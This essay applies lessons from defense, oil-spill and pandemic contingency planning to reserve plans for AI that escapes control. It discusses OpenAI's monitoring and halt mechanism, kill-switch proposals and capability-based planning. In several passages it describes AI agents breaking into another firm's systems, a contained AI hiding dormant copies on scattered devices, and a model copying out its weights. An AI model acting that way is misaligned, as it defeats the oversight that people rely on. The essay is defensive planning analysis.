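# Reserve plans for advanced AI: lessons from defense contingency planning and pandemic preparedness

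## What a reserve plan is and what it needs in order to work

Governments write plans for events they hope will never happen, but they don't always use them when those events occur. When Britain entered the First World War in 1914, officials followed the War Book, which listed what each department had to do and in what order. In 2020, when the coronavirus reached the United States, the White House set aside the National Security Council's *Playbook for early response to high-consequence emerging infectious disease threats* (2016), which an earlier administration had written for such an outbreak. AI developers and governments are now drawing up similar plans for AI systems that cause a disaster or get out of control, and most of the evidence on what makes such plans work comes from the older ones.

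A reserve plan is a plan prepared in advance for use if the main plan fails or a feared event occurs. Activation is the decision to put the plan into effect, together with the first actions that follow. A trigger is an observation or declaration, agreed beforehand, that calls for activation. The owner is the named office or person responsible for keeping the plan current, known and funded. Lead time is the time from the order to act until the action takes effect.

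OpenAI has a small reserve plan that shows most of these parts. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that the company was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring that the company built afterwards. Automated detectors watch models during training and testing, and the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring picking up something worrying. The highest-priority alerts page the safety, security and research teams. The plan's trigger is the teams' failure to establish within another 30 minutes that such an alert is a false positive, at which point the company expects them to pause the activity. The lead time is up to 35 seconds, which is how long OpenAI's *Control Room* says a central system of that name takes to halt a model's output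 after a decision to stop a job. If detectors and people use all the time they have, an hour passes before anyone gives the order, and lead time makes up about 1% of the total delay. The plan's owner is whoever keeps the paging list accurate over the years, and need not be one of the teams that answer the page.

OpenAI's main plan is to keep training models. Its prevention measures are sealed computing environments and alignment training (training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend), which should keep the alert from ever sounding. A reserve plan takes effect when those measures fail. Right after the break-in, OpenAI halted many of the models running on its research computers, then worked out job by job what could safely resume. That halt appears to have been improvised under pressure. It would become a reserve plan if someone wrote down, for next time, who stops what and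 on which signal.

Most writing on AI safety concerns prevention. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, complains that very little of it deals with what to do after a system has escaped human control. Gruetzemacher uses the definition of loss of control in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which covers cases where nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems and people could get control back only at enormous cost, or not at all. A response plan can help if people can still regain control. If they can't, the only useful work is done beforehand, to make computers, power stations and institutions harder to take over.

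### Three older bodies of practice

Military staffs plan for crises as routine peacetime work. In the United States, according to the Army War College's *Contingency Plans*, combatant commanders (the senior officers who each run operations in one region or field) prepare contingency plans when there is no crisis, either because classified national guidance directs them to or because they foresee trouble in their own theater. The least detailed kind of plan, a commander's estimate, sets out several possible courses of action and can be just a briefing or a memorandum. A base plan adds the concept of operations and the major forces. A reserve plan can therefore be brief. Military planning also has terms for changing course during an operation (a branch) and for what comes after it (a sequel), which AI plans mostly lack.

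Continuity of government means the arrangements that keep lawful authority working if leaders die, lose contact or have to flee. It developed alongside nuclear war planning, because a missile could destroy a capital in about half an hour and somebody still had to be able to give or withhold a lawful order. Planners worked on lines of succession, protected sites, communications and the list of attacks from which a president would choose. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the evidence on these plans comes from exercises, false alarms and declassified papers. It helps show whether leaders could and would have acted, but almost nothing about what would have followed.

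Pandemic planners prepare for an event that recurs. Health ministries stockpile drugs and masks, watch for outbreaks and write response plans in phases. The head of the World Health Organization can formally raise the alarm by declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), and since 2009 has done so for influenza, polio, Ebola, Zika, COVID-19 and mpox. Researchers can therefore compare activations across outbreaks of very different severity, some much milder than planners had feared. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) draws on this field, along with counter-terrorism and cybersecurity, because experts in these fields prepare for threats whose exact nature and timing they do not know.

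### What an AI reserve plan might contain

A developer can stop a training run. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it had halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. A developer can also correct or withdraw a model that customers already use. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a framework for doing this, from preparation and monitoring to emergency shutdown. Governments are also considering emergency powers. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, a bipartisan bill in Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it deems capable of catastrophic harm. California's governor proposed a state version in November 2026. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power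 to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) describes it as a set of interventions at several layers, with the deadline for reporting most safety incidents cut from 15 days to 48 hours.

A plan should also cover what happens after the shutdown. Gruetzemacher puts containment first, then removal of the threat, then recovery. The order matters because operators who lift containment before removing the threat would face the same danger again. Recovery may be a large job, since a shutdown wide enough to contain a dangerous system could also break supply chains and cut power to medical equipment.

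### Seven conditions

A reserve plan can fail in many ways, most of which involve not meeting one of seven conditions. Current AI plans and proposals illustrate each condition, often because they lack it.

1. The plan covers the event that comes. Wasil and colleagues found no AI-related risk in the US government's National Preparedness Report in 2024. China's national emergency plan of February 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases.
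2. It offers an option that leaders will order. The most drastic measures in Gruetzemacher's scheme shut down power and production and accept catastrophic side effects. Leaders are likelier to authorize a shutdown, Gruetzemacher argues, if they know that its harm will be manageable, which makes food and medicine reserves part of an AI plan.
3. It has a trigger. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response.
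4. Someone has the authority to act. Lawmakers want shutdown powers, but Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.
5. It has an owner. Wasil and colleagues propose a standing government unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers.
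6. The means are in stock. This covers equipment, supplies, trained staff and working switches. Cutting grid power, for example, may not stop a data center. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, cite two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and ran on with backup power.
7. People have practised it. Somani and colleagues want developers to hold regular exercises, and Wasil and colleagues want government drills whose results feed back into the plan.

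A plan can meet one condition and neglect the next. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the United States decided tomorrow to cut the power to an escaped AI system, neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. They argue that current proposals would not fix this, because the proposals cover who should decide but not how anyone would carry out the decision. Naming a decision-maker in a statute does not give that person the information needed to issue an order. Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, list what an official would have to find out first: where the incident is coming from, which mechanism would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. They call the person with technical control an "intervention owner", which is a different role from owning the plan.

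### The arithmetic

If each of the seven conditions has an independent 90% chance of holding, a plan that looks good on every one of them still has only about a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of working. Raising that to 90% would require each condition to have about a 98.5% chance of holding.

One weak condition can sharply lower the total. With six conditions at 0.9 and one at 0.3, the total drops to 16%. Raising one of the six strong conditions to 1.0 increases it only to 18%, while raising the weak one to 0.6 doubles it to 32%.

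The 0.9 figure and the assumption of independence are both illustrative. An office that takes a plan seriously tends to get the stockpile funded, the staff exercised and the trigger agreed, while a plan that nobody looks after deteriorates in all these respects. Because the conditions tend to hold or fail together, the chance that all of them hold is higher than it would be under independence. Suppose nine plans in ten have an active owner, and each of the other six conditions holds with probability 0.97 when there is an owner and 0.27 when there isn't. Each condition still holds in 90% of plans overall, since 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.9, but all seven hold in 0.9 × 0.97⁶, or about 75%, of plans. If the conditions always held or failed together, that share would reach its maximum of 90%.

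Dependence can also lower the share of plans that pass, because avoiding one fault can make another more likely. The measures strong enough to stop the worst event are often the ones leaders least want to order, and money for stockpiles may come out of the budget for exercises. In the extreme case, no plan has more than one fault, so the seven 10% chances of failure add up to 70% and only 30% of plans pass.

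Clustering is probably the stronger of the two, because ownership, money and practice clearly tend to occur together. If so, 48% is too low for plans whose conditions each hold 90% of the time. But in the example above, a plan without an owner meets on average fewer than two of its other six conditions, so fixing one fault does almost nothing for it. A severe event can also make several conditions fail together, as when a pandemic sickens the staff and empties the warehouses in the same month, but it also lowers each condition's 90% chance of holding.

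Multiplying can also make the estimate too low, because it treats every condition as indispensable, whereas leaders sometimes improvise around a missing one. The estimate can be too high because the seven conditions cover only whether people carry out the plan, and the action may still not work. For example, Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile AI system under containment might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start up again once operators relax.

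### Four outcomes, and which of them get studied

A reserve plan can end in one of four ways.

- Used and worked: the event came, leaders activated the plan, and it did less harm than it would have done without one.
- Used and failed: leaders activated the plan and it did not do its job. Between the world wars Britain planned to defend Singapore by sending a fleet. In late 1941 it could spare only two large warships, and Japanese aircraft sank both.
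- Set aside: the event came, and leaders ignored, forgot or rejected the plan.
- Never needed: the event did not come.

Sorting real cases takes some judgment. Deciding whether a plan worked requires a guess about what would have happened without it, and "worked" refers only to the job the plan was meant to do. The War Book could succeed in putting departments on a war footing even if the war went badly. Leaders may be right to set a plan aside if it was designed for a different kind of event. A plan that nobody needed may still have been worthwhile as a deterrent, as nuclear planners hoped, and Gruetzemacher expects credible containment to have a similar effect on an AI system weighing its chances of a takeover. False alarms, in which leaders activate a plan and the event turns out to be mild or never happens, don't fit the scheme well. They count here as uses, though success then means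 mostly that the activation used few resources and was easy to reverse.

Some of the four outcomes are much better documented than others. When a plan fails or goes unused during a disaster, legislatures open inquiries, lawyers sue and journalists track down the document. Newsweek reported that California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the company had lacked proper safeguards. A plan that quietly worked may leave only a memo. Suppose leaders activate ten plans, five work and five fail, and investigators write up four of the failures and one of the successes. Anyone relying on those five case studies would estimate a failure rate of 80%, when the actual rate is 50%.

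The imbalance also distorts conclusions about causes. An inquiry into a failed plan will nearly always find a vague trigger or an exercise whose findings nobody acted on, because investigators look for faults. Plans that worked may have had the same faults, but usually nobody has checked. A fault common among failures is good evidence of a cause only if it is rarer among comparable successes. Organizations err in the other direction when they describe themselves. OpenAI itself wrote the descriptions of its pause and its 35-second halt, and a company has strong reason to write up the mechanisms that work.

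## Deciding whether a reserve plan is worth making

An organization can write a plan just to look prepared. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke argues that many disaster plans are like this. He calls them "fantasy documents", plans for catastrophes that nobody has experience handling but that managers and officials present as promises they can keep. If the same is true of plans for a runaway AI system, writing them may reassure the public without protecting anyone.

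### Plans that reassure

The idea came out of the Exxon Valdez oil spill. On 24 March 1989, the supertanker ran onto a reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound and lost about 260,000 barrels of crude. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, Clarke recalls learning at the public library in Valdez, where the Alaska pipeline ends, that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill.

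Before the Exxon Valdez spill, Alyeska, the company that oil companies jointly owned to run the Alaska pipeline, was responsible for the first response to a spill. Its 1987 plan included a scenario for a spill of 200,000 barrels. The scenario assumed 5-knot winds, clear communication and every agency doing its part on time. Crews would recover half the oil at sea and another 15% from the shore, and only 5% would stay in the environment. *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (Clarke, 1989) compares this scenario with what happened. Alyeska had unloaded the boom (floating barrier) from its only available barge, and reloading it took ten hours. Responders had 4,000 gallons of dispersant on hand and needed nearly 500,000. By the third day, winds of 70 miles an hour made it unsafe for boats and aircraft to approach the tanker.

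Nobody had come close to recovering 65% of such a spill. Clarke wrote in 2010 that no response on open water had yet reached even 20%. The planners had applied assumptions that hold for small spills in sheltered water to a huge one. Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, describes the same mistake in civil defense, where planners treated nuclear war as a larger version of the floods and storms they knew. The US Postal Service worked out who would replace whom after a nuclear attack and what transport would remain, but members of Congress asked in the early 1980s who would be left to write letters.

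State regulators in Alaska insisted that Alyeska's plan include a large-spill scenario. Alyeska covered it in two pages, which began by calling such a spill highly unlikely, and the regulators approved the plan. Nobody needed to lie for this to happen. Clarke blames a "disqualification heuristic", a habit of discounting bad news (a tanker could foul miles of coast) and dwelling on good news (12 years without a major accident).

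A plan like this could be worse than none. Guillén notes that the book is inconsistent about whether fantasy documents have no effect or do harm by making people less vigilant, and suspects that they do harm. Some invented figures show how small an increase in risk could cancel a plan's benefit. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year. A plan costs $10 million a year, has a 30% chance of working and would save $5 billion if it worked. The expected saving is $15 million a year (0.01 × 0.3 × $5 billion), which is $5 million more than the plan costs. But if trust in the plan leads people to neglect prevention, and the yearly risk rises from 1% to 1.005%, the extra expected loss is about $5 million, which cancels the gain.

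Some of those involved in Alaska thought the strategy was sound and the response was just too slow, since the water stayed calm for the first two days. The disagreement matters because money can fill an empty dispersant tank but can't fix a plan that depends on a recovery rate no one has achieved. Clarke chose the dozen or so cases to illustrate the idea of fantasy documents, so they can't show how common such documents are. According to Guillén, Clarke's book also includes several disasters that realistic planning made less severe.

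### Eisenhower's reply

On 14 November 1957 President Eisenhower told a conference of the National Defense Executive Reserve, whose members were to fill government posts in a national emergency, that "plans are worthless, but planning is everything". *Plans are worthless, but planning is everything* (Hely, 2019) retells the story that led up to the remark. Before the First World War, American officers trained on maps of Alsace-Lorraine. Reformers judged the region irrelevant to American forces and switched to maps of the United States, but a few years later American troops were fighting in Alsace-Lorraine.

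In the longer passage that Shtar reproduces in *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning is Everything*, Eisenhower reasons that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so it will not happen the way anyone planned. The first step is to throw out the plans and start again, but people who haven't been planning can't start intelligently. On this view, it mattered little which maps the officers used, because they were learning how to move and supply an army.

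The experience of planning helps in a response only if the people who plan also respond, or are at least still around to advise those who do. If a consultant writes the plan, the consultant is the one who learns from it. The planners also have to work on hard versions of the problem. Alyeska's planners could not learn to cope with confusion from a scenario in which every message got through. The skill they gain must also be useful without special equipment, or someone must have bought the equipment. Planning experience could not make up for the 496,000 gallons of dispersant that were missing.

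Some people in Alaska did well outside the official plans. Alyeska's plan called for a boom across Sawmill Bay, the site of an important salmon hatchery, within six hours of even a small spill, but no major organization put one there for several days. Fishers from Cordova and other villages pooled their money, bought boom from as far away as Japan and Europe, and kept the oil out. They knew the water and had a strong reason to act. Eisenhower was right that such knowledge matters more than the plan document, but people can also gain it without writing plans.

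### What COVID-19 showed

The pandemic allowed a much larger comparison, because researchers had scored countries' preparations just before it began. In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which rated 195 countries out of 100 by using public information to answer 140 questions. According to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*, the United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, while the average was about 40. Both countries then suffered badly. In 2020 NTI's *The U.S. and COVID-19* pointed out that the United States had scored zero for public confidence in government and ranked 175th for access to healthcare. Britain's main pandemic plan was a 2011 strategy for influenza. As Clarke's work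 would lead one to expect, researchers who score countries from published documents may also give credit for a fantasy document.

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), the largest early test of preparedness scores, found no meaningful link between the scores, overall or by component, and either infections per person or deaths per infection. It used estimates for 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021, adjusted for conditions that governments can't quickly change, such as age, altitude and income. Higher trust was linked to fewer infections. If that link is causal, there would have been 12.9% fewer infections worldwide if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, and 40.3% fewer if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in other people. Causality is a large assumption, because trusting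 societies also tend to be less corrupt and more equal, and about 60% of the variation in infections remained unexplained.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, reached a more favorable result for 183 countries. They measured excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) during 2020 and 2021. To adjust for age, they divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at American rates. For example, two countries might each lose 1,000 people per million. If American rates predict 2,000 deaths per million in the older country and 500 in the younger one, their ratios are 0.5 and 2, so the younger country did four times as badly.

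Before this adjustment, the correlation between index scores and excess death rates was +0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero. Afterwards it was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have lower ratios. With income held constant, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower (the world average was 1.79). But the link disappeared when the team used death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist* instead of those from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). Several authors also worked at NTI, which helped make the index.

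### Why the studies disagree

Very early studies made prepared countries look worse because those countries tend to have older populations and to count their deaths more fully. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, confirmed that better-prepared countries had more complete data. The results also depended on timing. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that across major EU countries and the United Kingdom, the correlation between index scores and death rates was +0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021.

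These factors don't explain the gap between the two large studies, because Bollyky and colleagues also used IHME estimates, corrected for under-reporting and adjusted deaths per infection for age. One likely reason is that they first removed the effect of income and other background conditions from the outcomes, then compared what was left with the unadjusted index scores. Rich countries score higher on the index, so removing the effect of income also removes part of any real effect of preparedness. If the background conditions accounted for half the variation in scores, the estimated effect would be half its true size. But trust was still linked with infections after the same procedure, so the link between preparedness and infections was probably weaker.

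For countries scoring below 40, IHME's death estimates are generally two to three times those of the World Health Organization, and few of these countries have reliable death records to check them against. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* by using only 59 countries with complete monthly death counts, but this left out most poor countries. Higher scores were associated with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When the team separated advanced from emerging economies, the link weakened and in most years was no longer statistically significant. Smaller groups make a real effect harder to detect, but the result suggests that much of the original link reflected the difference between richer and poorer countries. A briefing from New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre (PHCC) reports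 that scores strongly predicted lower excess mortality in non-island countries but had no meaningful relationship with it on islands, perhaps because islands can close their borders.

Ledesma and colleagues found that government effectiveness had the strongest correlation with the death ratio of any measure they tested, at −0.60. The correlation for having a national public health emergency plan was −0.23, and with income held constant the plan's effect was too small to distinguish from zero. So the index seems mostly to have measured how well a state works in general. These results are weak support for plans, but they aren't evidence that plans are useless, because none of these studies recorded whether a government used its plan, as South Korea and Taiwan did in early 2020, or set it aside.

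### Why plans that pay go unfunded

Even a good plan may not get the money it needs. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) used American data on natural disasters, government spending and election returns to show that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage.

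At that rate, $100 million of preparedness would prevent $1.5 billion of damage, but the president who spends it may get no political benefit. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance of it happening within a four-year term is only about 8%. If it happens later, a successor benefits, and even then voters can't see which houses would have flooded without the spending, whereas people who receive disaster relief know they received it. The estimate of $15 of damage prevented per dollar comes from natural disasters, which are frequent enough to measure. No comparable figure exists for a plan against an event that has never happened.

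Later research suggests that voters do care about preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarizes a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who conclude that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes research by Bechtel and Mannino, who attribute opposition to poor information about the advantages of preparedness over relief rather than to a lack of personal experience of disasters. Both findings can be consistent with the election results, since voters may value preparedness when they hear about it but not notice it when they vote. If so, publishing what a plan costs and what it should save could win it some support. But it would also give officials a reason to exaggerate the savings, which is how fantasy documents start.

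### Telling a workable plan from a reassuring one

A good way to start assessing a reserve plan is to spend an hour calling a few of the people it lists, chosen at random, to find out whether anyone maintains it. One of the responders listed in BP's spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico was a marine biologist who had died years earlier, and the plan included a prediction of little harm to walruses, which don't live in the Gulf. *National Geographic* reported in 2010, in a passage that UNB Libraries reproduces, that companies had pasted such material from older Arctic plans.

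A plan can list correct telephone numbers and still be unrealistic, so the reader should check its substance next. Alyeska's plan fails each of these checks.

| Check | Sign of a workable plan | Alyeska's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Work out what the largest scenario needs and count what is available | Enough in stock, or a contract with a delivery time that fits | Less than 1% of the dispersant needed |
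| Compare the promised result with the best anyone has achieved | The promise is no better than the record | 65% recovery promised, when no one had reached 20% |
| Make one assumption fail | The plan gives a second-best action | Good weather and perfect communications throughout |
| Ask what its owner bought, hired or changed because of it | Entries in a budget or a staff list | Spill team moved mainly to other duties in the early 1980s |

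A plan that fails only the stock check may be worth funding. If a plan fails the comparison with past results, planners should promise less and put more money into prevention. They should also tell the public that the plan is weak, since people who know this have less reason to relax.

The comparison is hardest to make for AI, because nobody has had to recover from a full loss of control. Planners will have to extrapolate from smaller events, as the oil companies did, and should state where the extrapolation might not hold. OpenAI's 35-second halt, for instance, applies to jobs on computers that the company controls. It is no evidence that anyone could stop a model that had already copied itself to machines elsewhere.

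## Choosing the events the plan must cover

When the coronavirus reached Britain in January 2020, the government's only pandemic strategy was for influenza. Officials had published it in 2011, expected it to work for other respiratory diseases too, and never revised it. By the end of March ministers had in effect dropped it. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, the first report of the public inquiry she chairs, blames this partly on the strategy and partly on the risk assessments behind it.

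### Two scenarios and the gap between them

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, regularly assessed the risk of national emergencies. For each kind of risk, departments wrote a "reasonable worst case", a challenging but plausible version of the event to plan against. The 2019 assessment had two for infectious disease. In the first, an influenza pandemic would make half the population ill and kill 820,000 people. In the second, an "emerging infectious disease", the category for everything else, would harm 2,000 people and kill another 200. COVID-19 later killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, about a quarter of the deaths in the influenza scenario and a thousand times the deaths in the other.

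The smaller scenario came from the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a disease caused by another coronavirus. In 2013 the health department's expert committee on dangerous pathogens thought a similar outbreak was likely, but warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The department still used SARS as its only model. Hallett calls this a significant error, because it encouraged planners to think that only influenza could cause a pandemic.

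Officials also made opposite assumptions in the two scenarios about what a government can do. They assumed that basic contact tracing (finding the people a patient may have infected) would control the outbreak of the emerging disease, but for influenza they left out the effect of any countermeasures. So they expected tracing to work in an outbreak of a few thousand cases, and nobody worked out what it would take to trace contacts in a much larger one.

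Between 2008 and 2019, the assessments repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked for it and received only a health agency's interim plan from 2003 and another agency's internal plan for MERS, a related disease. She is not satisfied that the national plan ever existed.

### What the 2011 strategy assumed

According to the strategy, it would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new virus in its country of origin or on arrival in the UK, and local measures to slow it could not be relied on to gain time. The strategy therefore covered a pandemic in which half the population had symptoms and up to 2.5% of those people died. With the 2020 population of about 67 million, that comes to as many as 837,500 deaths (67 million × 0.5 × 0.025). Planners were to be ready for 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them in the worst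 three. As Hallett points out, "well prepared" meant able to manage deaths on this scale, not to prevent them.

The strategy included advice on hygiene, staying at home and limiting close contact, but it had no arrangements for mass testing or for large-scale contact tracing, border screening or quarantine. It did not cover suppression, which means reducing infections enough that the epidemic shrinks. Healthy people were to carry on with their normal lives as far as possible, and the government would rely on them to follow advice voluntarily, with legal compulsion as a last resort. The strategy did not consider a lockdown. The Treasury did not plan for one either, and George Osborne, who ran it until 2016, told the inquiry that as far as he knew no other Western treasury had.

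On 23 March 2020 the government ordered people to stay at home. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the inquiry that there were no guidelines for when to impose a lockdown and no clear expectations of what it would achieve. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, said the government had abandoned the strategy because it was "woefully inadequate". Hallett replies that Hancock had been responsible for it since July 2018, and that by March 2020 dropping it could no longer improve the country's preparations.

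Hancock also argued that assuming the spread was unstoppable did more damage than preparing for the wrong virus. He had an interest in blaming a doctrine he inherited, but his argument fits the numbers. The influenza scenario was deadlier than COVID-19 turned out to be, so the planners had not underestimated how bad a pandemic could be. Mass testing and tracing would have helped against a coronavirus even if they had been planned for influenza, and a coronavirus plan that treated the spread as inevitable would still have lacked them.

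The two mistakes were connected. Influenza typically passes from one person to the next in about three days, while early COVID-19 took about five, which gave contact tracers more time to reach people before they infected others. Planners who considered only influenza therefore had more reason to give up on tracing.

### The defense of the worst case

Influenza was the best-supported forecast. It had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, experts across the Western world ranked it first, and Hallett accepts that it remains the greatest pandemic risk. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's civil emergencies secretariat, told the inquiry that her staff lacked the capacity to plan for many pandemic scenarios. The idea was to use the risk assessment to decide which capabilities to build, then adapt them quickly to whatever happened.

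Some of the planning for influenza worked. Hospitals used protective equipment that the government had stockpiled for an influenza pandemic, and officials based the Coronavirus Act 2020 partly on a draft bill for one. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, said he only "half" agreed with Hancock about the doctrine, because a government also needs a practical plan for when everything else fails.

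These are good reasons to include influenza, but they only weakly support leaving out everything else. Even if experts correctly put the chance that influenza causes the next pandemic at 60%, a plan that works only for influenza would fail four times in ten. Hammond's approach can avoid this only if the chosen scenario requires the capabilities that other events would need. A scenario with 820,000 deaths and no countermeasures requires hospital beds and mortuaries but not tracing teams, because the planners have already assumed that tracing won't work.

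Several advisers had noticed the problem. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, reported unease that people might mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction. In October 2013 the government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, wrote to the prime minister that officials used the risk assessment fairly well for handling emergencies but unevenly for preventing them. He raised the point twice more in 2014. Hallett concludes that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable after SARS and MERS. That is easier to say in hindsight, but the planners only had to ask what they would do if a disease like SARS spread more easily, which didn't require predicting a pandemic.

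### What has replaced the strategy

In January 2025 the UK Government (2025) agreed that planners should not rely on a single worst case, but still defended a challenging worst case as the right benchmark for general-purpose capabilities. It rejected Hallett's proposal for a single UK-wide emergency strategy as unwieldy. It also promised to pilot, by 2026, a risk assessment based on how prepared the country is rather than how likely each event is. In a July implementation update, the UK Government (2025) reported that work on the pilot had begun with the Royal Academy of Engineering, which had recommended the approach in 2021.

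The Department of Health and Social Care published its replacement for the 2011 strategy, the *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), on 25 March 2026. It covers five routes of infection: respiratory, oral, blood or sexual, touch, and carriers such as mosquitoes. Its goals for 2030 include contact tracing that can expand quickly and diagnostic tests for the whole population if necessary. Officials marked the old strategy's web page, the UK Government's *Responding to a UK flu pandemic* (2011), as withdrawn only when the new strategy was published, six years after ministers had stopped following the old one.

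DHSC still quotes an unmitigated worst case, now 840,000 deaths, but it no longer bases all its planning on that number. The new strategy is explicitly not a plan for responding to a pandemic. The department has tested a draft respiratory response plan in a national exercise and said it would adapt that plan to the other four routes of infection during 2026. Until it finishes, Britain risks the opposite problem of having capabilities that suit many diseases but no finished plan for using them against most routes of infection. The department's senior official, Christopher Wormald, told the inquiry that it had been "overreliant on plans". That criticism is fair, but someone still has to assign responsibilities for the response.

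### Finding the assumptions that could fail

Assumption-Based Planning is a five-step method for finding the assumptions in an existing plan that could make it fail if they proved wrong. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, developed it for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when the army's main assumption, that its enemy would be the Soviet Union, was becoming outdated.

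1. List the plan's assumptions by asking, for each action, what must be true for it to make sense. The load-bearing ones are those whose failure would force a major change to the plan.
2. Find the vulnerable ones. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could break it during the period the plan covers. Planners don't have to agree on a probability.
3. Choose signposts, which are observable signs that an assumption is becoming more or less likely to fail.
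4. Take shaping actions now to influence whether the assumption holds.
5. Take hedging actions now to prepare for its failure.

The 2011 strategy assumed that nobody could contain a pandemic virus. This assumption was load-bearing, because the expected deaths and the lack of large-scale tracing both followed from it. It was also vulnerable, because health authorities had stopped SARS in 2003 by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. A signpost would have been any country controlling a respiratory outbreak this way, as South Korea did with MERS in 2015. The hedge would have been a small testing and tracing service with a worked-out plan to expand. Because the assumption was pessimistic, shaping would have meant trying to make it false, for example by paying for research on faster tests.

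The method works best on assumptions that have been written down, as this one was in the strategy. It is less reliable for beliefs so widely shared that nobody thinks to list them. Osborne said that nobody had thought a lockdown was a possible policy until China began one in 2020.

OpenAI's 35-second halt depends on the model running only on computers that the company controls, which may not always be true. The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed that models can get into another company's systems, although copying out an entire model is a further and harder step.

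One signpost would be a model completing, in a sealed test, every step needed to copy its weights (the numbers that make up the model) to an outside machine. This would be a reason to strengthen the hedge but would not by itself activate the reserve plan. One shaping action is to limit how fast data can leave the company's network. Copying one terabyte of weights would take about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second but about 28 hours at ten megabytes per second, so the lower limit would give staff much longer to notice.

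The hedge is an advance agreement with the large cloud companies. Each company would name someone on call, and the developer would give the companies a way to recognize its model. Both sides would also settle what legal authority a cloud company needs to close the account running the copy. This hedge also depends on an assumption, that the copy ends up with a company that has signed. It would do little about a copy spread across thousands of hijacked home computers.

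### Asking what many scenarios need

Capability-based planning starts with a set of widely differing scenarios, including unlikely ones. Planners work out what each scenario would require and check what the government could already do in the time available. Then they choose what to build, favoring capabilities needed in many scenarios and adding a few that matter only in the worst ones. They repeat the exercise as threats change. For pandemics, extra hospital capacity helps in nearly every scenario, influenza antivirals help in one, and insect control is mainly for diseases that insects carry. Even if officials had thought a coronavirus pandemic unlikely, including a single scenario of one would have put large-scale tracing on the list of capabilities to consider.

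The plan depends on which scenarios planners choose. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) that the US government derived its Target Capabilities List from 15 national scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism. Those scenarios dated from the mid-2000s and kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed.

To limit this bias in their own work on AI, Mengesha and colleagues fixed the dimensions of their scenario library in advance. The library covers loss of control, concentration of power, and biological and cyber threats involving AI. Each class of threat has three dimensions with two possible values each, which gives eight combinations. For loss of control, the dimensions are whether few or many actors have access to the AI capability, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. The team looked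 for a scenario to fit each combination, preferring the more severe where several fitted, and ended up with nearly 30.

They define a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed model, and list 65. For each scenario, a rater first answers three yes-or-no questions, which the team calls gates:

- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
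- Would the response fail without it?

The rater then scores its effectiveness and its side effects on three-point scales.

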